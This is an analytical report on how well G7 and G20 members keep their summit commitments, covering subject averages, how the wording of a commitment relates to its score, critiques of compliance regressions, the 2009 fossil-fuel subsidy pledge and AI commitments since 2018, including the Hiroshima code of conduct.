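### Averages that move

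The G7's compliance on trade, 70% overall, was much higher for later summits. *G7 performance on trade* (Davies, 2026) reports an average of 52% for the summits of 1975–2003 and 78% for those of 2004–2024.

Part of this rise probably reflects a change in what the leaders promised. Earlier summits focused on lower tariffs and freer trade, while recent ones have linked trade to supply chains, critical minerals and security. Davies reports that promises that make these links score higher than other trade promises. Russia's exclusion in 2014 also contributed slightly. Russia had the lowest trade score in Bracht and Nguyen's table, and leaving it out raises the average by about three points.

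Scores on Ukraine have changed much faster. Yudina (2026), in *G7 performance on Ukraine*, gives 100% for the promises of 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea, then 88% for 2015 and 56% for 2016. The score rose to 94% for 2017, fell to 66% for 2018 and was 100% again for 2022, after the full-scale invasion. The group scored only 19 promises on Ukraine between 1992 and 2024, so many of the annual figures must rest on one or two promises. The overall average of 83% would have poorly predicted most of these scores.

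### Strong ministries with regular meetings

The G20 scores partly fit Kokotsis's earlier explanation that strong ministries with frequent meetings follow through better. Macroeconomic policy and financial regulation, the main subjects of finance ministers, score well, as does labour, whose ministers first met in 2010. Gender equality has one of the lowest scores, and the G20's working group on women's empowerment first met in 2024. Both dates come from the South African G20 Presidency's *G20@20 Review Final Report* (2025).

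Reform of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank doesn't fit the pattern, since finance ministries also lead on it and it scores only 69%. Corruption doesn't fit either. The G20 has had an anti-corruption working group since 2010, with two-year action plans and a co-chair to provide continuity, but the Toronto score for crime and corruption is 60%. The ministers responsible did not meet as a group until 2020, though, so weak ministerial attention could still explain the score.

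In the South African G20 Presidency's survey, 80% of members rated the G20's work on corruption at least somewhat effective, a more favourable view than the Toronto scores suggest. The survey results on trade are closer to the Toronto scores, with 30% of members calling the G20's work somewhat ineffective, while none said this of its work on macroeconomic policy. But members were judging the G20's influence as well as whether governments had kept their promises. Around half chose the standstill as one of the G20's most effective outcomes.

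Ministerial meetings seem more closely linked to compliance when the comparison is within a single subject. *G7 performance on energy* (Kokotsis, 2026) reports 100% compliance in years when energy ministers met or the leaders created a formal intergovernmental energy body. *G7 performance on climate change* (Pirzada, 2026) found compliance 10% higher in years when environment ministers met. On gender equality, *G7 France* (Kulik, 2026) found that the summits with the highest compliance, averaging 90%, coincided with two ministerial meetings on the subject, while those with the lowest, averaging 61%, came in years with only one.

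Ministers also tend to meet more often when their governments already care about a subject, and Ukraine is the clearest example. From 2014 to 2020, G7 foreign ministers met or issued statements on Ukraine about twice a year, and compliance averaged 79%. From 2021, they did so about 14 times a year, and compliance averaged 88% for the promises of 2021–2024. Yudina uses this evidence to recommend monthly meetings, but Russia's 2022 invasion probably caused both the more frequent meetings and the higher compliance. In 2021, the ministers met or issued statements at least 11 times, yet compliance with that year's promises was only 63%.

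### A standing international body

An organisation with permanent staff can monitor a promise and remind governments of it after the summit. Kirton matches six G20 subjects with such organisations: macroeconomic policy with the International Monetary Fund, financial regulation with the Financial Stability Board, taxation with the OECD, development with the World Bank, labour with the International Labour Organization and trade with the WTO. Follow-through on these six subjects averages 74%, against 71% for all subjects.

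The six subjects average 73% and the others 69%, weighted by the number of scored promises. Excluding macroeconomic policy removes about half of this gap. Trade scores below average even though it has one of the strongest organisations, with binding rules and regular monitoring. The comparison is weak in any case because several of the other subjects have organisations too, including the World Health Organization and the International Energy Agency. Having an organisation can't explain much if almost every subject has one. How much power each organisation has might matter more, but the scores don't measure it.

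Promises that name an outside body have above-average follow-through in some subjects and below-average follow-through in others. Davies gives 79% for G7 trade promises that refer to the WTO, and Pirzada gives the same figure for climate promises that refer to the UN climate convention, both above the average for their subject. Kokotsis gives 78% for energy promises that refer to outside agencies, seven points below the energy average.

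### Cost and opposition at home

Governments are likely to find promises harder to keep when they have to spend money, give up power or offend an organised group of voters. The Toronto group has scored only one G7 promise on reforming international financial institutions, and the results offer some support for this. The promise was made in 2009 and had three parts (Erthal 2026, *G7 performance on international financial institutional reform*). All nine members helped to expand an emergency credit line for the International Monetary Fund. However, Canada, France and Italy took no steps towards choosing the heads of international financial institutions competitively, and Russia had not adopted a change to the Fund's voting rules. Erthal concludes that stabilising finances is politically easier than redistributing power.

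The Rio scores are consistent with this. Members scored 93% on supporting clean energy supply chains, a promise that most energy ministries could meet with existing programmes, and 52% on reforming the United Nations and other international institutions.

But governments sometimes keep expensive promises. Warren (2026), in *G7 performance on health*, reports 90% compliance on Covid-19, one of the costliest problems the G7 has faced, and only 65% on mental health. During the pandemic, voters wanted action, and doing nothing would have been worse. A promise's cost is therefore a poor guide to whether governments will keep it unless the pressure to keep it is also known, and the Toronto scores record neither. A proper test would require someone to rate each promise's cost and likely opposition before seeing its score.

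### Easier promises in some fields

Macroeconomic policy may have the highest score in the table because its promises are easy to keep. At Rio the leaders said their fiscal policies would "safeguard fiscal sustainability", "remain growth-friendly" and encourage investment. Many ordinary budgets could count towards at least one of those aims, and 15 of the 21 members received full marks. In an older example, every member scored +1 on a 1996 commitment to a "medium-term strategy" of sound budgets and low inflation, according to the G8 Research Group's *G7/8 Summit Compliance Data Sets by Issue, 1985-2013* (2015).

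G7 governments did much worse when the leaders promised a particular economic result. In *G7 performance on macroeconomic policy*, Aslam (2026) gives a score of 63% for achieving strong growth after the pandemic and 50% for restoring growth to the level expected before it. Macroeconomic policy did not stand out in 1975–1989, when most of the economic promises that von Furstenberg and Daniels scored were numerical targets. The high modern scores may therefore reflect the kind of promise as much as the strength of finance ministries.

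Aslam also found that 17 ambitious macroeconomic promises averaged 88%, against 81% for the other 17. This seems to contradict this explanation, but that depends on what "ambitious" means. Kokotsis uses the word for energy promises with strongly binding language. If Aslam uses it the same way, a firmly worded promise to do something easy would count as ambitious.

The scores show that a finance ministry or a standing body doesn't guarantee good compliance. They can't separate the effect of ministers' meetings from the effect of the urgency that prompts those meetings. They also can't separate the effect of low cost from the effect of an easy promise, because a promise that requires little is usually cheap to keep and attracts little opposition.

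### Do more commitments mean better compliance?

Kirton argues that compliance tends to be higher on subjects with more commitments, which he calls "the more the merrier". Macroeconomic policy has the most G20 commitments, at 530, and the highest compliance score. Financial regulation, with 325 commitments, also scores well.

Most of the other subjects don't follow this pattern. A correlation of 1 would mean that scores rose exactly in line with the number of commitments, and 0 would mean no such relationship. Across the 19 subjects in Kirton's tables, the correlation is about 0.4. Leaving out regional security, with its single score, reduces it to 0.25, and leaving out macroeconomic policy as well makes it slightly negative, at about −0.1. Development has 415 commitments and a below-average score. (Kirton's text also credits digital policy with 250 commitments, but the yearly figures in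 his table add up to 150.)

The G7's record also doesn't support the idea that leaders comply more on subjects where they make more commitments. G7 leaders have made 571 commitments on climate change and 339 on macroeconomic policy, but compliance is 11 points higher on macroeconomic policy.

A more plausible version of the claim compares summits within one subject. Davies reports that the six summits with the highest trade compliance belonged to a group averaging at least 22 trade commitments each, more than double the usual 10. An exploratory analysis by Nikolaeva and Kirton also found that higher G20 compliance coincides with more commitments. In *Raising Compliance with G20 Commitments*, Rapson and Kirton found a significant relationship between compliance and the number of commitments on the same subject, but they considered ministerial meetings and binding language more plausible causes.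 On development, however, Kirton reports that compliance is higher when there are fewer commitments.

Leaders probably write more about a subject when their governments are already working on it, which would produce this pattern even if the extra commitments had no effect. The count can also rise without any extra promise. For example, the G8 Research Group's data set lists the 1996 pledge on a medium-term strategy as two commitments with identical wording and compliance scores. Adding sentences to a communiqué is therefore not a promising way to improve compliance.

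### Using a subject average in a forecast

Leaders also word their promises differently from subject to subject. Some commitments include catalysts, which are details that might help compliance, such as a deadline, a sum of money or a named body. Larionova, Rakhmangulov and Shelepov (2018), in *G20 Catalysts by Issue Area*, found catalysts in 82% of the G20's commitments on reforming financial institutions from 2008 to 2015. Their *G20 Commitments with Catalysts* (2018) puts the share for all subjects at 41%. Yet compliance on reform of financial institutions is below average.

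Catalysts don't explain the gap between macroeconomic policy and trade either. *G20 Compliance Performance by Issue Area, 2008–2015* (2018), by the same three researchers, gives separate averages for commitments without any catalyst, equivalent to 80% for macroeconomic policy, 72% for development and 64% for trade. But this comparison doesn't account for other differences in how the commitments are worded.

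The ranking of subjects also varies by government. In Bracht and Nguyen's figures, France scored about 90% on macroeconomic policy and 45% on trade, while the European Union scored 80% and 82%. Knowing a commitment's subject would therefore help a lot in predicting whether France will follow through, but hardly at all for the European Union.

Kirton's average for G20 financial regulation includes no promises made after 2018, so it can't reflect the change in the United States, which scored only 27% on the promises made at the Rio summit.

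For G20 commitments, the kind of promise usually affects a forecast more than the subject does. The average score for trade promises is only four points below the average for all subjects, but at the 2009 Pittsburgh summit, the promise to support open trade scored 32 points higher than the promise not to raise barriers. A forecaster should start with the most similar earlier promises and use the subject average for a small adjustment, if at all.

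Even a recent average for the right subject can mislead forecasters. Before the Kananaskis summit, the G7's average score on trade commitments was 70% over the long run, 78% since 2004 and 96% for 2020–2024. The only trade commitment scored from Kananaskis, the critical minerals roadmap, got 31%.

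## How the wording of a commitment relates to its score

Leaders can word a promise firmly or loosely and, separately, can include or leave out a sum, a deadline or the name of a body that must act. The table gives a real promise for each combination.

| | Precise | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| Strong verb | New Delhi, 2023: "commit to halve the digital gender gap by 2030" | Kananaskis, 2025: "determined to enhance border management and enforcement" |
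| Weak verb | Lyon, 1996: "support and work together for" a World Bank contribution of about $2 billion to debt relief | Kananaskis, 2025: "reiterate our commitment to peace and stability in the Middle East" |

A government can keep the border promise by hiring a few guards, even though the wording sounds firm. The promise on the gender gap names a result that anyone with the right statistics could check.

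### Three lists of verbs

The Global Governance Program sorts verbs into strong ones, such as "pledge" and "promise", and weak ones, such as "stand ready", by how strongly they bind governments politically. Its manual gives three ways to do this. The simplest uses the list that analysts consult to decide which statements count as commitments. Verbs that normally create a commitment are strong, and verbs that create one only in some contexts are weak. The second is a separate list from September 2020. The third, from *Ambition-Adjusted G7 Commitments and Compliance* (Kirton 2026), depends mainly on whether the members promise to do more than before.

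The methods disagree about some of the commonest verbs in communiqués:

| Verb | Simplest method | 2020 list | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Strong | Weak | Not listed |
| Reaffirm a commitment | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Continue | Strong | Not listed | Weak |
| Promote | Weak | Strong after "will" | Strong |
| Support | Weak | Weak, but strong after "will" | Weak |

Sentences with two verbs are harder to code. The manual lets coders go by the first verb, the strongest verb, the average or the context.

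Even one coder can code the same verb differently from one commitment to the next. When Kirton classified all 128 commitments from the 1996 Lyon summit, he coded "resolved" as strong in a promise to combat corruption but weak in a promise to complete negotiations on trade in services, although the latter included a deadline. He also coded "urge" as strong in some places and weak in others.

### Amounts, dates and actors

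To measure a commitment's precision, coders look for catalysts such as deadlines and sums of money, scoring each one 1 if the text contains it and 0 if it doesn't. The Global Governance Program defines a target as a number or percentage, and counts a promise to implement an initiative "fully" as a target of 100%. Deadlines of up to a year and longer deadlines are separate catalysts. Coders also record whether the text names an agent to carry out the work, such as a particular fund or international organisation.

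This system is simple, but it doesn't account for size. Promises of $5 million and $500 billion both get a 1 for money. So does a promise to "increase financial support" without naming any sum, so a commitment can have the money catalyst without being precise.

An older scheme by Juricevic (2000), in *Compliance with G8 Commitments*, gives a commitment up to five points for ambition. It can earn one point each for launching a new initiative, naming specific measures, setting a target date for them, creating an international institution and taking up a new subject. A commitment that continues an old policy gets no point for a new initiative but can still earn points for its measures and date. Juricevic gives "We agree to" as an example of wording that launches something new, so a verb that is weak on the 2020 list can earn a full point under this scheme.

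### What the regressions found

The largest study of wording uses 5,994 marks for G7 members and 7,940 for G20 members, from summits up to 2021. Rapson and Kirton report in *AI for Global Governance* that the G7 has fully met 62% of its commitments and the G20 54%. These figures are almost certainly the share of members' marks that show full compliance, not the share of commitments that every member kept. At Kananaskis, 66% of marks showed full compliance, while 20% of commitments were kept by every member.

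The G20's average percentage score of 71% is, on its own, compatible with any full-compliance rate from 42% to 71%. If 54% of the marks behind that average are +1, about 34% must be 0 and 12% must be −1.

Rapson and Kirton used a binomial regression to estimate how each feature is related to the chance of full compliance, holding the others constant. They counted partial compliance as failure. For the G20, they found a 37% increase for strong verbs, a 40% decrease for dates, a 37% decrease for multi-year periods and a 55% decrease for sums of money. These figures can't be changes in probability, as Rapson and Kirton call them, because they also report a 110% increase for macroeconomic policy, which would raise a probability of 54% to 113%. For the G7, they report a 166% increase for social policy, which would raise a probability of 62% to 165%.

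The figures make sense as changes in odds, which this kind of regression normally produces. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 54% chance means odds of 0.54 ÷ 0.46 = 1.17. A strong verb multiplies those odds by 1.37, giving 1.61, which is a chance of 1.61 ÷ 2.61 = 62%. The table applies both readings to a promise that starts with a 54% chance.

| Feature of a G20 promise | Reported change | New chance, if the change is in odds | New chance, if it is in probability |
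|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers met before the summit | +55% | 65% | 84% |
| Ministers met after the summit | +49% | 64% | 80% |
| The member hosted the summit | +46% | 63% | 79% |
| Strong verb | +37% | 62% | 74% |
| Multi-year period | −37% | 43% | 34% |
| Date | −40% | 41% | 32% |
| Sum of money | −55% | 35% | 24% |
| Macroeconomic policy | +110% | 71% | 113% |

A strong verb adds about 8 percentage points, a date subtracts about 13, and a sum of money subtracts about 19. A promise with both a strong verb and a date would have a 49% chance, slightly lower than a promise with neither. For the G7, Rapson and Kirton report no effects for verbs, dates or money. The largest effect they report for a feature of the text is for mentioning democracy or human rights, which is associated with a 105% increase in the odds.

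Their earlier article, *Raising Compliance with G20 Commitments*, used 5,407 compliance scores on 277 commitments and measured average scores instead of full compliance. Strong verbs were associated with scores about 12 points higher, and specific dates with scores about 15 points lower. The Global Governance Program calls the verb the strongest predictor in that study, but the estimate for dates is larger. Because the two studies share most of their G20 data, the later one does not independently confirm the earlier one.

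The number of marks also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. All 20 or so members receive a mark for the same text, so 7,940 marks represent only about 400 wordings. If marks for the same commitment have a correlation of 0.2, the true standard error for a feature of the wording is √(1 + 19 × 0.2) = 2.2 times the one calculated by treating marks as independent. A result that appears to be four standard errors from zero could then be less than two. Rapson and Kirton describe no correction for this in either article.

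### How well the model predicts

With all the variables included, among them the state of the economy and which country hosted the summit, Rapson and Kirton's models have a McFadden's pseudo R² of 0.073 for G7 compliance and 0.083 for G20 compliance. This statistic measures how much better a model fits than one that gives every commitment the same chance of being kept, and is not strictly a share of variation. Rapson and Kirton conclude that much of compliance may depend on unknown factors or be random.

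Yet Rapson and Kirton also report that a model can predict compliance with 88% accuracy for the G7 and 86% for the G20. Always guessing that a member would fully comply would be right 62% of the time for the G7 and 54% for the G20. Their ordinary regression reached 67%, a modest improvement on guessing. The 88% and 86% figures come from a random forest that combines the predictions of 500 decision trees. Each tree sorts commitments by a series of questions, such as whether the text contains a date and whether ministers met.

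Rapson and Kirton tested the models on a holdout set, meaning data they had not used to build them, but they do not explain how they chose it. If they picked individual marks at random, most promises would have had some marks in the training data and others in the test. Suppose 16 of the 20 marks for one promise are in the training data and nearly all are +1. A random forest can identify the promise from its combination of subject, summit and wording, then correctly predict +1 for the other four members, even if it cannot predict the marks for a new promise.

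The Kananaskis marks give a rough idea of how much this could help. Someone who knew only whether full compliance was the more common result for each promise could guess 122 of the 160 marks correctly, or 76%, compared with 66% for guessing full compliance every time. Knowing which governments usually score high would probably improve the guesses further. The random forest may also have found real patterns that the simpler regression missed, but the reported accuracy doesn't show how much each contributed. A better test would be to build the model on summits up to, say, 2018 and use it to predict the results of later ones.

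Rapson and Kirton's predictions for the 2023 New Delhi summit don't seem to depend much on wording. Of the 20 promises with the lowest expected compliance, eight concern trade. All eight have the same predicted chance of compliance, 30–40%, and the same three members most at risk of not complying: Indonesia, Mexico and Turkey. Only three of the 20 contain a date. One of these, the promise to halve the digital gender gap by 2030, has a better predicted chance than a vague promise to support policies that enable trade.

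### Verbs and deadlines in other studies

In most simple comparisons, commitments with strong verbs also score higher. The table gives average percentage scores, with the number of commitments in brackets where it is known. The first and third rows come from Kirton, Warren and Rapson (2021), in *Creating Compliance with G20 and G7 Climate Change Commitments*, and the second is calculated from a list in the Global Governance Program's manual. The energy figures are from Kokotsis and the Lyon figures are from Kirton.

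| Promises | Strong verbs | Weak verbs |
|---|---|---|
| G20 climate, 2015–2020 | 77% (7) | 67% (14) |
| G20 climate, 2009–2018 | 81% (13) | 61% (16) |
| G7 climate, from 1985 | 75% (54) | 72% (38) |
| G7 energy | 86% | 81% |
| G7, all subjects, Lyon 1996 | 78% (12) | 60% (9) |

The G20 climate evidence is consistent with the first row. Kirton and colleagues write in their introduction that compliance with G20 climate promises rose when the language was "low binding", but this is probably a mistake, because their results, conclusion and appendix all link strong verbs to higher compliance.

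The gaps in the table are less certain than they look. The 19-point difference in the second row has a standard error of about 8, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But three of the 13 strongly worded promises, all scoring 85–90%, come from a single sentence in 2014 saying the leaders' actions "will support" sustainable development, economic growth and certainty for business. The G7 climate gap is only three points, and the energy gap could easily be due to chance, since Kokotsis had only 33 promises in total. Two promises on Iraq, Libya and North Korea, both scoring 25%, account for over half of the Lyon gap.

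The evidence on deadlines is more mixed. In the G20 regressions, deadlines are associated with lower compliance, but Kokotsis reports 88% compliance for G7 energy commitments with deadlines, compared with 85% for all energy commitments. *G7 France: The Évian Summit* reports 76% for G7 climate commitments with a deadline and 74% for all of them. In the G20, Kirton and colleagues found higher compliance with climate commitments that had deadlines of six months or less.

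These results may be compatible. A deadline within six months often concerns something officials can finish quickly, such as submitting a plan or joining an agreement. A deadline of 2030 is more likely to concern a result that takes years of spending. Combining both kinds under "mentions a date" would hide this difference. The G7 averages also don't control for the subject, the summit or anything else, and two or three points are too few to support advice on drafting.

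Some claims about catalysts are based on even less evidence. In financial regulation, the Global Solutions Initiative article reports 100% compliance for promises that mention G20 finance ministers and 85% for those that mention a past summit, but each figure comes from a single promise.

*Do Ambitious G7 Commitments Secure Less Compliance?* (Burton 2016) measured a commitment's ambition by its content instead of its verb. Burton rated a commitment least ambitious if it named neither an instrument nor an outcome, and most ambitious if it named both. She studied 108 commitments from the six summits of 2010–2015 and found a correlation of −0.78 between ambition and compliance. Muskoka, the most ambitious summit, had the lowest compliance, and Elmau, the least ambitious, had the highest.

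The correlation is strong, but Burton describes comparing each summit's average ambition with its average compliance. If the correlation comes from six pairs of averages, it is not significant at the usual 5% level. Her result still fits the regressions, in which promises that commit governments to more content score lower and promises with firmer verbs score higher.

### The mistaken 35%

Kirton concluded that the G7's weakly worded promises from Kananaskis had "only 35% compliance", compared with 78% for strongly worded ones. The Global Governance Program's manual repeats this as a finding and calls it perhaps paradoxical, because weakly worded promises should be easier to keep.

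The 35% is the result of a formula. Kirton wanted an ambition-adjusted score, so that a summit could not earn a high mark by promising little. He classified 12 of the 20 promises as strong and eight as weak, and halved the score of the weak ones. He then combined the two groups according to their size:

0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 35% = 61%

The 35% is therefore a score after the halving. In van Nieuwstadt and Goheen's interim marks, the eight weakly worded promises average 71%, and half of that gives Kirton's figure. These promises include ones to "reiterate" a commitment to peace, "sustain" investments and "develop a roadmap". Before the halving, the gap was seven points rather than 43.

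In the van Nieuwstadt and Goheen final report, strongly worded commitments average 84% and weakly worded ones 74%. The critical minerals roadmap, which scored 31%, accounts for most of this gap. Without it, the weakly worded commitments average 80%.

The choice of verb list matters just as much. Four of the eight promises that count as weak under Kirton's rule begin with "We will", which counts as strong on the 2020 list. If those four are moved to the strong group, the scores are 80% for strong wording and 81% for weak, so the gap disappears.

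Adjusting scores for ambition is reasonable, because an average of 80% means less if the promises were trivial. But halving is arbitrary, and the verb is a poor measure of ambition. The formula halves the score for supporting countries with debt problems but not the score for enhancing border management. Kirton also uses the verbs to argue that G7 ambition has declined, since the share of strongly worded commitments was 93% in 1975, 51% in 1996 and 60% in 2025. But the 2025 figure covers only the 20 scored promises, while the earlier figures cover every commitment from a summit.

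### "Inefficient" subsidies in the "medium term"

At Pittsburgh in September 2009, G20 leaders committed to phase out "inefficient fossil fuel subsidies that encourage wasteful consumption" in the "medium term". "Phase out" is strong wording that sounds definite. The White House fact sheet *The Pittsburgh Summit* called the effort groundbreaking and listed improved energy security and more money for other needs as expected benefits.

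Almost every other term is open to interpretation. The Los Angeles Times' *G-20 leaders to pledge to end subsidies for fossil fuels* described the pledge as "purposely vague", with no date, no definition of a subsidy and no method of policing. A government could argue that its subsidies were efficient, that they did not encourage waste or that the medium term had not ended. The leaders also sensibly protected help for poor people with energy costs, but many governments could describe cheap petrol for everyone as such help.

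According to IISD's *G-20 leaders announce fossil-fuel subsidy phase-out, though details lacking*, the leaders cited research by the OECD and the International Energy Agency that ending fossil-fuel subsidies by 2020 would cut greenhouse gas emissions in 2050 by 10%. They did not promise to end the subsidies by 2020.

At Seoul the next year, the leaders reaffirmed the promise and added "with timing based on national circumstances", which loosened it further. The G20 Research Group gave this version an interim score of +0.16, or 58%. Its *2010 Seoul G20 Final Compliance Report* (2011), published less than three months later, raised the score to +0.37, or 68%. Ten of the 19 countries got +1, six got 0, and China, Germany and Turkey got −1. Italy moved from −1 to +1 between the two reports.

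Campaigners were much harsher. Oil Change International and Earth Track's *G20 Fossil-Fuel Subsidy Phase Out* (2010) found that no G20 country had taken new action because of the Pittsburgh promise. This does not directly contradict the Toronto marks, which cover a later period and count action whether or not the promise caused it. IISD's *The First Year of the G-20's Commitment on Fossil-Fuel Subsidies* was milder. It credited the G20 with putting the subject on international agendas but concluded that much of the work remained.

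Subsidy data do not easily settle the matter. *G20 Agrees On Phase-Out Of Fossil Fuel Subsidies* (Mason and Ennis 2009, Reuters) reported that governments worldwide were spending some $300 billion a year to hold down fuel prices when the leaders made the promise. But Earth Track and its partner found that outside data often conflicted with what governments had reported to the G20. Without an agreed definition, a government could leave a tax break for oil producers off its list and still claim to have reported everything.

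Even with a fixed definition, the subsidy total depends on the world oil price as well as on policy. Suppose petrol costs $1.00 a litre on the world market and a government sells it at $0.60, a subsidy of $0.40. If the world price falls to $0.80, the subsidy halves to $0.20, and if it rises to $1.20, the subsidy grows to $0.60, though the government has made no new decision to keep or break its promise. A fair test would separate changes in domestic prices and tax rules from changes in the price of oil.

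G20 members later began reviewing one another's fossil-fuel subsidies, according to T20 Brasil. These reviews can cover individual tax breaks and price controls in more detail than a summit scorecard can. But because the leaders never set a deadline, reviewers still can't determine whether a government is late.

### Why precise promises score lower

One explanation is that precise wording makes the scoring stricter. Suppose a government spends $60 billion a year on fuel subsidies. Under the Pittsburgh text, cutting $2 billion is a step towards phasing them out, and an analyst could reasonably award full marks. If the leaders had promised to halve the subsidies in six years, the Global Governance Program, which divides a target equally between the years, would require cuts of $5 billion a year. The same $2 billion would earn only partial marks.

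The Gleneagles aid promise gives this explanation some support. Its score rose from 61–72% to 83% after the leaders replaced the promise and its deadline with a general reaffirmation, although aid still fell far short of the original target.

Leaders may also be more likely to name a sum when a problem is expensive to solve, and a date when it will take years. In that case, removing the sum or date would raise the score a little because the marking would be easier, but the problem would be just as hard to solve. The regressions control for subject, but subjects such as climate change include both cheap and expensive promises.

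Neither explanation accounts for the higher scores of strongly worded promises, since a strong verb doesn't usually change what a government has to do. *Raising Compliance with G20 Commitments* suggests that strong language could create a shared sense of urgency, though Rapson and Kirton caution that the effects may not be causal. It seems more likely that governments use strong verbs when they already intend to act. A sherpa can accept "we will" if the government already has a bill before parliament, but will insist on "we support" if the finance ministry has refused the money. In that case, the verb would help predict compliance, but changing it in the final draft would not change what governments do.

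Repetition is another possible reason. The Global Governance Program codes "reaffirm" and "reiterate" as weak partly because it assumes that the earlier promise remains unmet. Weak verbs would then mark promises that had already proved difficult. The renewals of the trade standstill fit this idea, since most scored lower than the original. Among the manual's 16 weakly worded G20 climate promises, however, the ten that repeat an earlier commitment average 65%, higher than the 55% average for the other six. With so few promises, the ten-point difference means little, but repetition doesn't explain why both groups score below the 81% for strong wording.

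An experiment could isolate how a commitment's precision affects its score. Researchers would give two groups of analysts the same evidence about the same governments, but one group would score a vague version of the commitment and the other a precise version. If the second group gave lower scores, the wording alone would be the cause. To test whether leaders attach numbers to harder problems, other researchers could rate the difficulty of each commitment before anyone scored it.

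Until someone does this, a forecaster can reasonably lower the estimate for a G20 promise that contains a large sum or a distant deadline, and raise it slightly for a strong verb. But advising leaders to leave out the figures would be a mistake, because no one can calculate the shortfall on a promise with no amount or date, such as the subsidy promise. The aid target had both, so anyone could calculate that donors were $19 billion short in 2010.

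## What governments have promised on AI since 2018

G7 leaders have made more than 100 promises on artificial intelligence, and most are more like the vague fossil-fuel subsidy pledge than the Gleneagles aid target. None of the promises up to 2025 includes a sum of money, and only two include a deadline. The Toronto group has scored a few of the G7 promises. Governments have also issued declarations at a separate series of AI summits, which began in Britain in 2023. In November 2026 a smaller group of governments and companies signed another text in Paris.

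### More promises, fewer about risk

Canada put AI on the G7 leaders' agenda when it hosted the Charlevoix summit in 2018. In *G7 AI Governance*, Kirton (2025) counts 24 AI commitments from that summit, very few from the next five, and the most from Kananaskis in 2025. The table gives these counts and the AI commitments that the Toronto group has scored. The scores for 2018–2023 come from Kirton, the 2024 score from Rudolph and MacKellar, and the 2025 scores from van Nieuwstadt and Goheen.

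| Summit | AI commitments | What the scored commitment promised | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | 24 | Promote retraining for people at risk of missing out on new jobs | 75% |
| Biarritz, 2019 | 1 | Continue to explore ways to advance work on AI | 100% |
| Virtual, 2020 | 0 | – | – |
| Cornwall, 2021 | 1 | Aim to rally partners around an open, "human centric" approach | 94% |
| Elmau, 2022 | 0 | – | – |
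| Hiroshima, 2023 | 6 | Set up the Hiroshima AI process | 100% |
| Apulia, 2024 | 25 | Ensure that AI fosters inclusion and equal opportunities at work | 94% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | 48 | Sustain investment in AI adoption by small firms | 88% |
| | | Adopt AI to help build secure energy systems | 88% |

Kirton's own total is 127 rather than 105 because he includes 22 Kananaskis commitments on quantum technologies. Members of the same research group count differently. Scott, in *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, counts 23 AI commitments for 2018. She also reports that more than 85% of the 33 technology commitments in 2024 were on AI, which would be at least 29 rather than 25.

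Some of the entries barely qualify as promises. The Kananaskis commitments include "We will power AI now and into the future" and "We recognize the need to respect intellectual property rights". The second expresses an opinion and would fail a strict reading of the Toronto group's own five tests for a commitment.

The subject of the promises has also changed. Kirton classes 21 of the 24 Charlevoix commitments as dealing with the risks of AI, but only eight of the 47 in the Kananaskis statement on AI. Most of the other Kananaskis commitments concern getting businesses and public services to use more AI. The G20 has promised less on AI. Five of its 195 commitments from Johannesburg in 2025 concern AI, and Kirton calls most of those five unambitious.

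### What the scored promises required

The four scored commitments from 2018–2023 average 92% compliance, well above the G7's long-run average of 78% for all subjects. Kirton concludes that what leaders promise together on AI, their governments "then do back home". But the group scored only four of the 32 AI commitments from those years, and those four required very little.

At Biarritz, the leaders said they would continue to explore ways to understand and share research results and best practices. A government could meet this commitment by sending officials to a few conferences. At Cornwall, they said they would "aim to rally all partners" around their approach to AI, ahead of a meeting of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a research forum that Canada and France had promoted. At Hiroshima, they asked ministers to set up a working group and hold discussions by the end of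 the year. The retraining promise was the only one of the four that called for domestic programmes, and it had the lowest score, although G7 governments were already running such programmes.

The scoring guideline for the Apulia commitment made a demanding-sounding promise easy to keep. The leaders said they would work to "ensure" that AI makes employment more inclusive and gives people equal opportunities. Rudolph and MacKellar define "ensure" as making something certain to happen, but a government needed only four "strong actions" for full marks (+1) and didn't have to show that AI had made hiring or promotion fairer. Strong actions could include funding research into how AI will change work, supporting AI-related job openings or teaching children about AI. Attending meetings counted as a weak action. Seven members got +1 and France got 0.

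At Kananaskis, the G7 promised small firms that it would "sustain" investments in existing programmes. Japan and the United States got partial marks for this promise, and Japan and the United Kingdom got partial marks for the energy promise. Across these two commitments and the Apulia one, 19 of the 24 marks (79%) are +1, meaning full compliance, and none is −1.

The average of Kirton's four scores and the three later ones is 91%. Kirton also lists two promises to close digital divides, made at Apulia and Kananaskis, among the AI commitments. Both scored 94%, and including them brings the average back to 92%.

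Much of the gap in scores between AI and other subjects comes from timing. Three of the seven AI commitments date from 2021–2024, when G7 scores were high on almost everything. The five AI commitments scored since 2021 average 93%, compared with 88% for all commitments from the same summits, counting Kananaskis twice. A five-point lead, based on five easy promises, is too small to show that governments take AI promises more seriously than others. Of the seven commitments, only the Hiroshima process directly concerned the governance of advanced AI models.

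### The Hiroshima code of conduct

The Hiroshima AI process was the G7's response to generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code. Leaders ordered it in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, and wanted discussions held by the end of the year. On 30 October they published a set of guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems.

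The code lists eleven actions for developers, including testing their systems for risks before and after release, watching for misuse, publishing what the systems can and can't do, and sharing information about incidents. Developers should also protect their systems against theft, help users recognise AI-generated material and safeguard personal data. The code has no penalties, and governments did not promise to write it into law.

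At Apulia the leaders promised to develop a "brand" for organisations that report under the code. The OECD opened the reporting system in February 2025. Organisations answer a questionnaire about their own practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations had reported by that spring, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies such as NTT and SoftBank.

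The reports help outsiders compare how companies describe their safety work, but companies write the reports themselves and can leave out whatever they would rather not discuss. The Toronto score of 100% for the process is therefore reasonable as a mark for G7 governments, which did what they had promised on time, but it isn't evidence that any developer changed its behaviour.

At Kananaskis the leaders promised to "raise awareness" of the reporting system and to publish a toolkit for organisations that use AI. These promises extend the Hiroshima work but add no new commitments for the companies that build the most capable models.

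### Evian: a meeting with executives and few promises

G7 leaders invited the heads of major AI companies to the final session of their Evian summit in June 2026. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, calls this only the second formal session with business representatives during a G7 summit. The first was with internet executives at Deauville in 2011.

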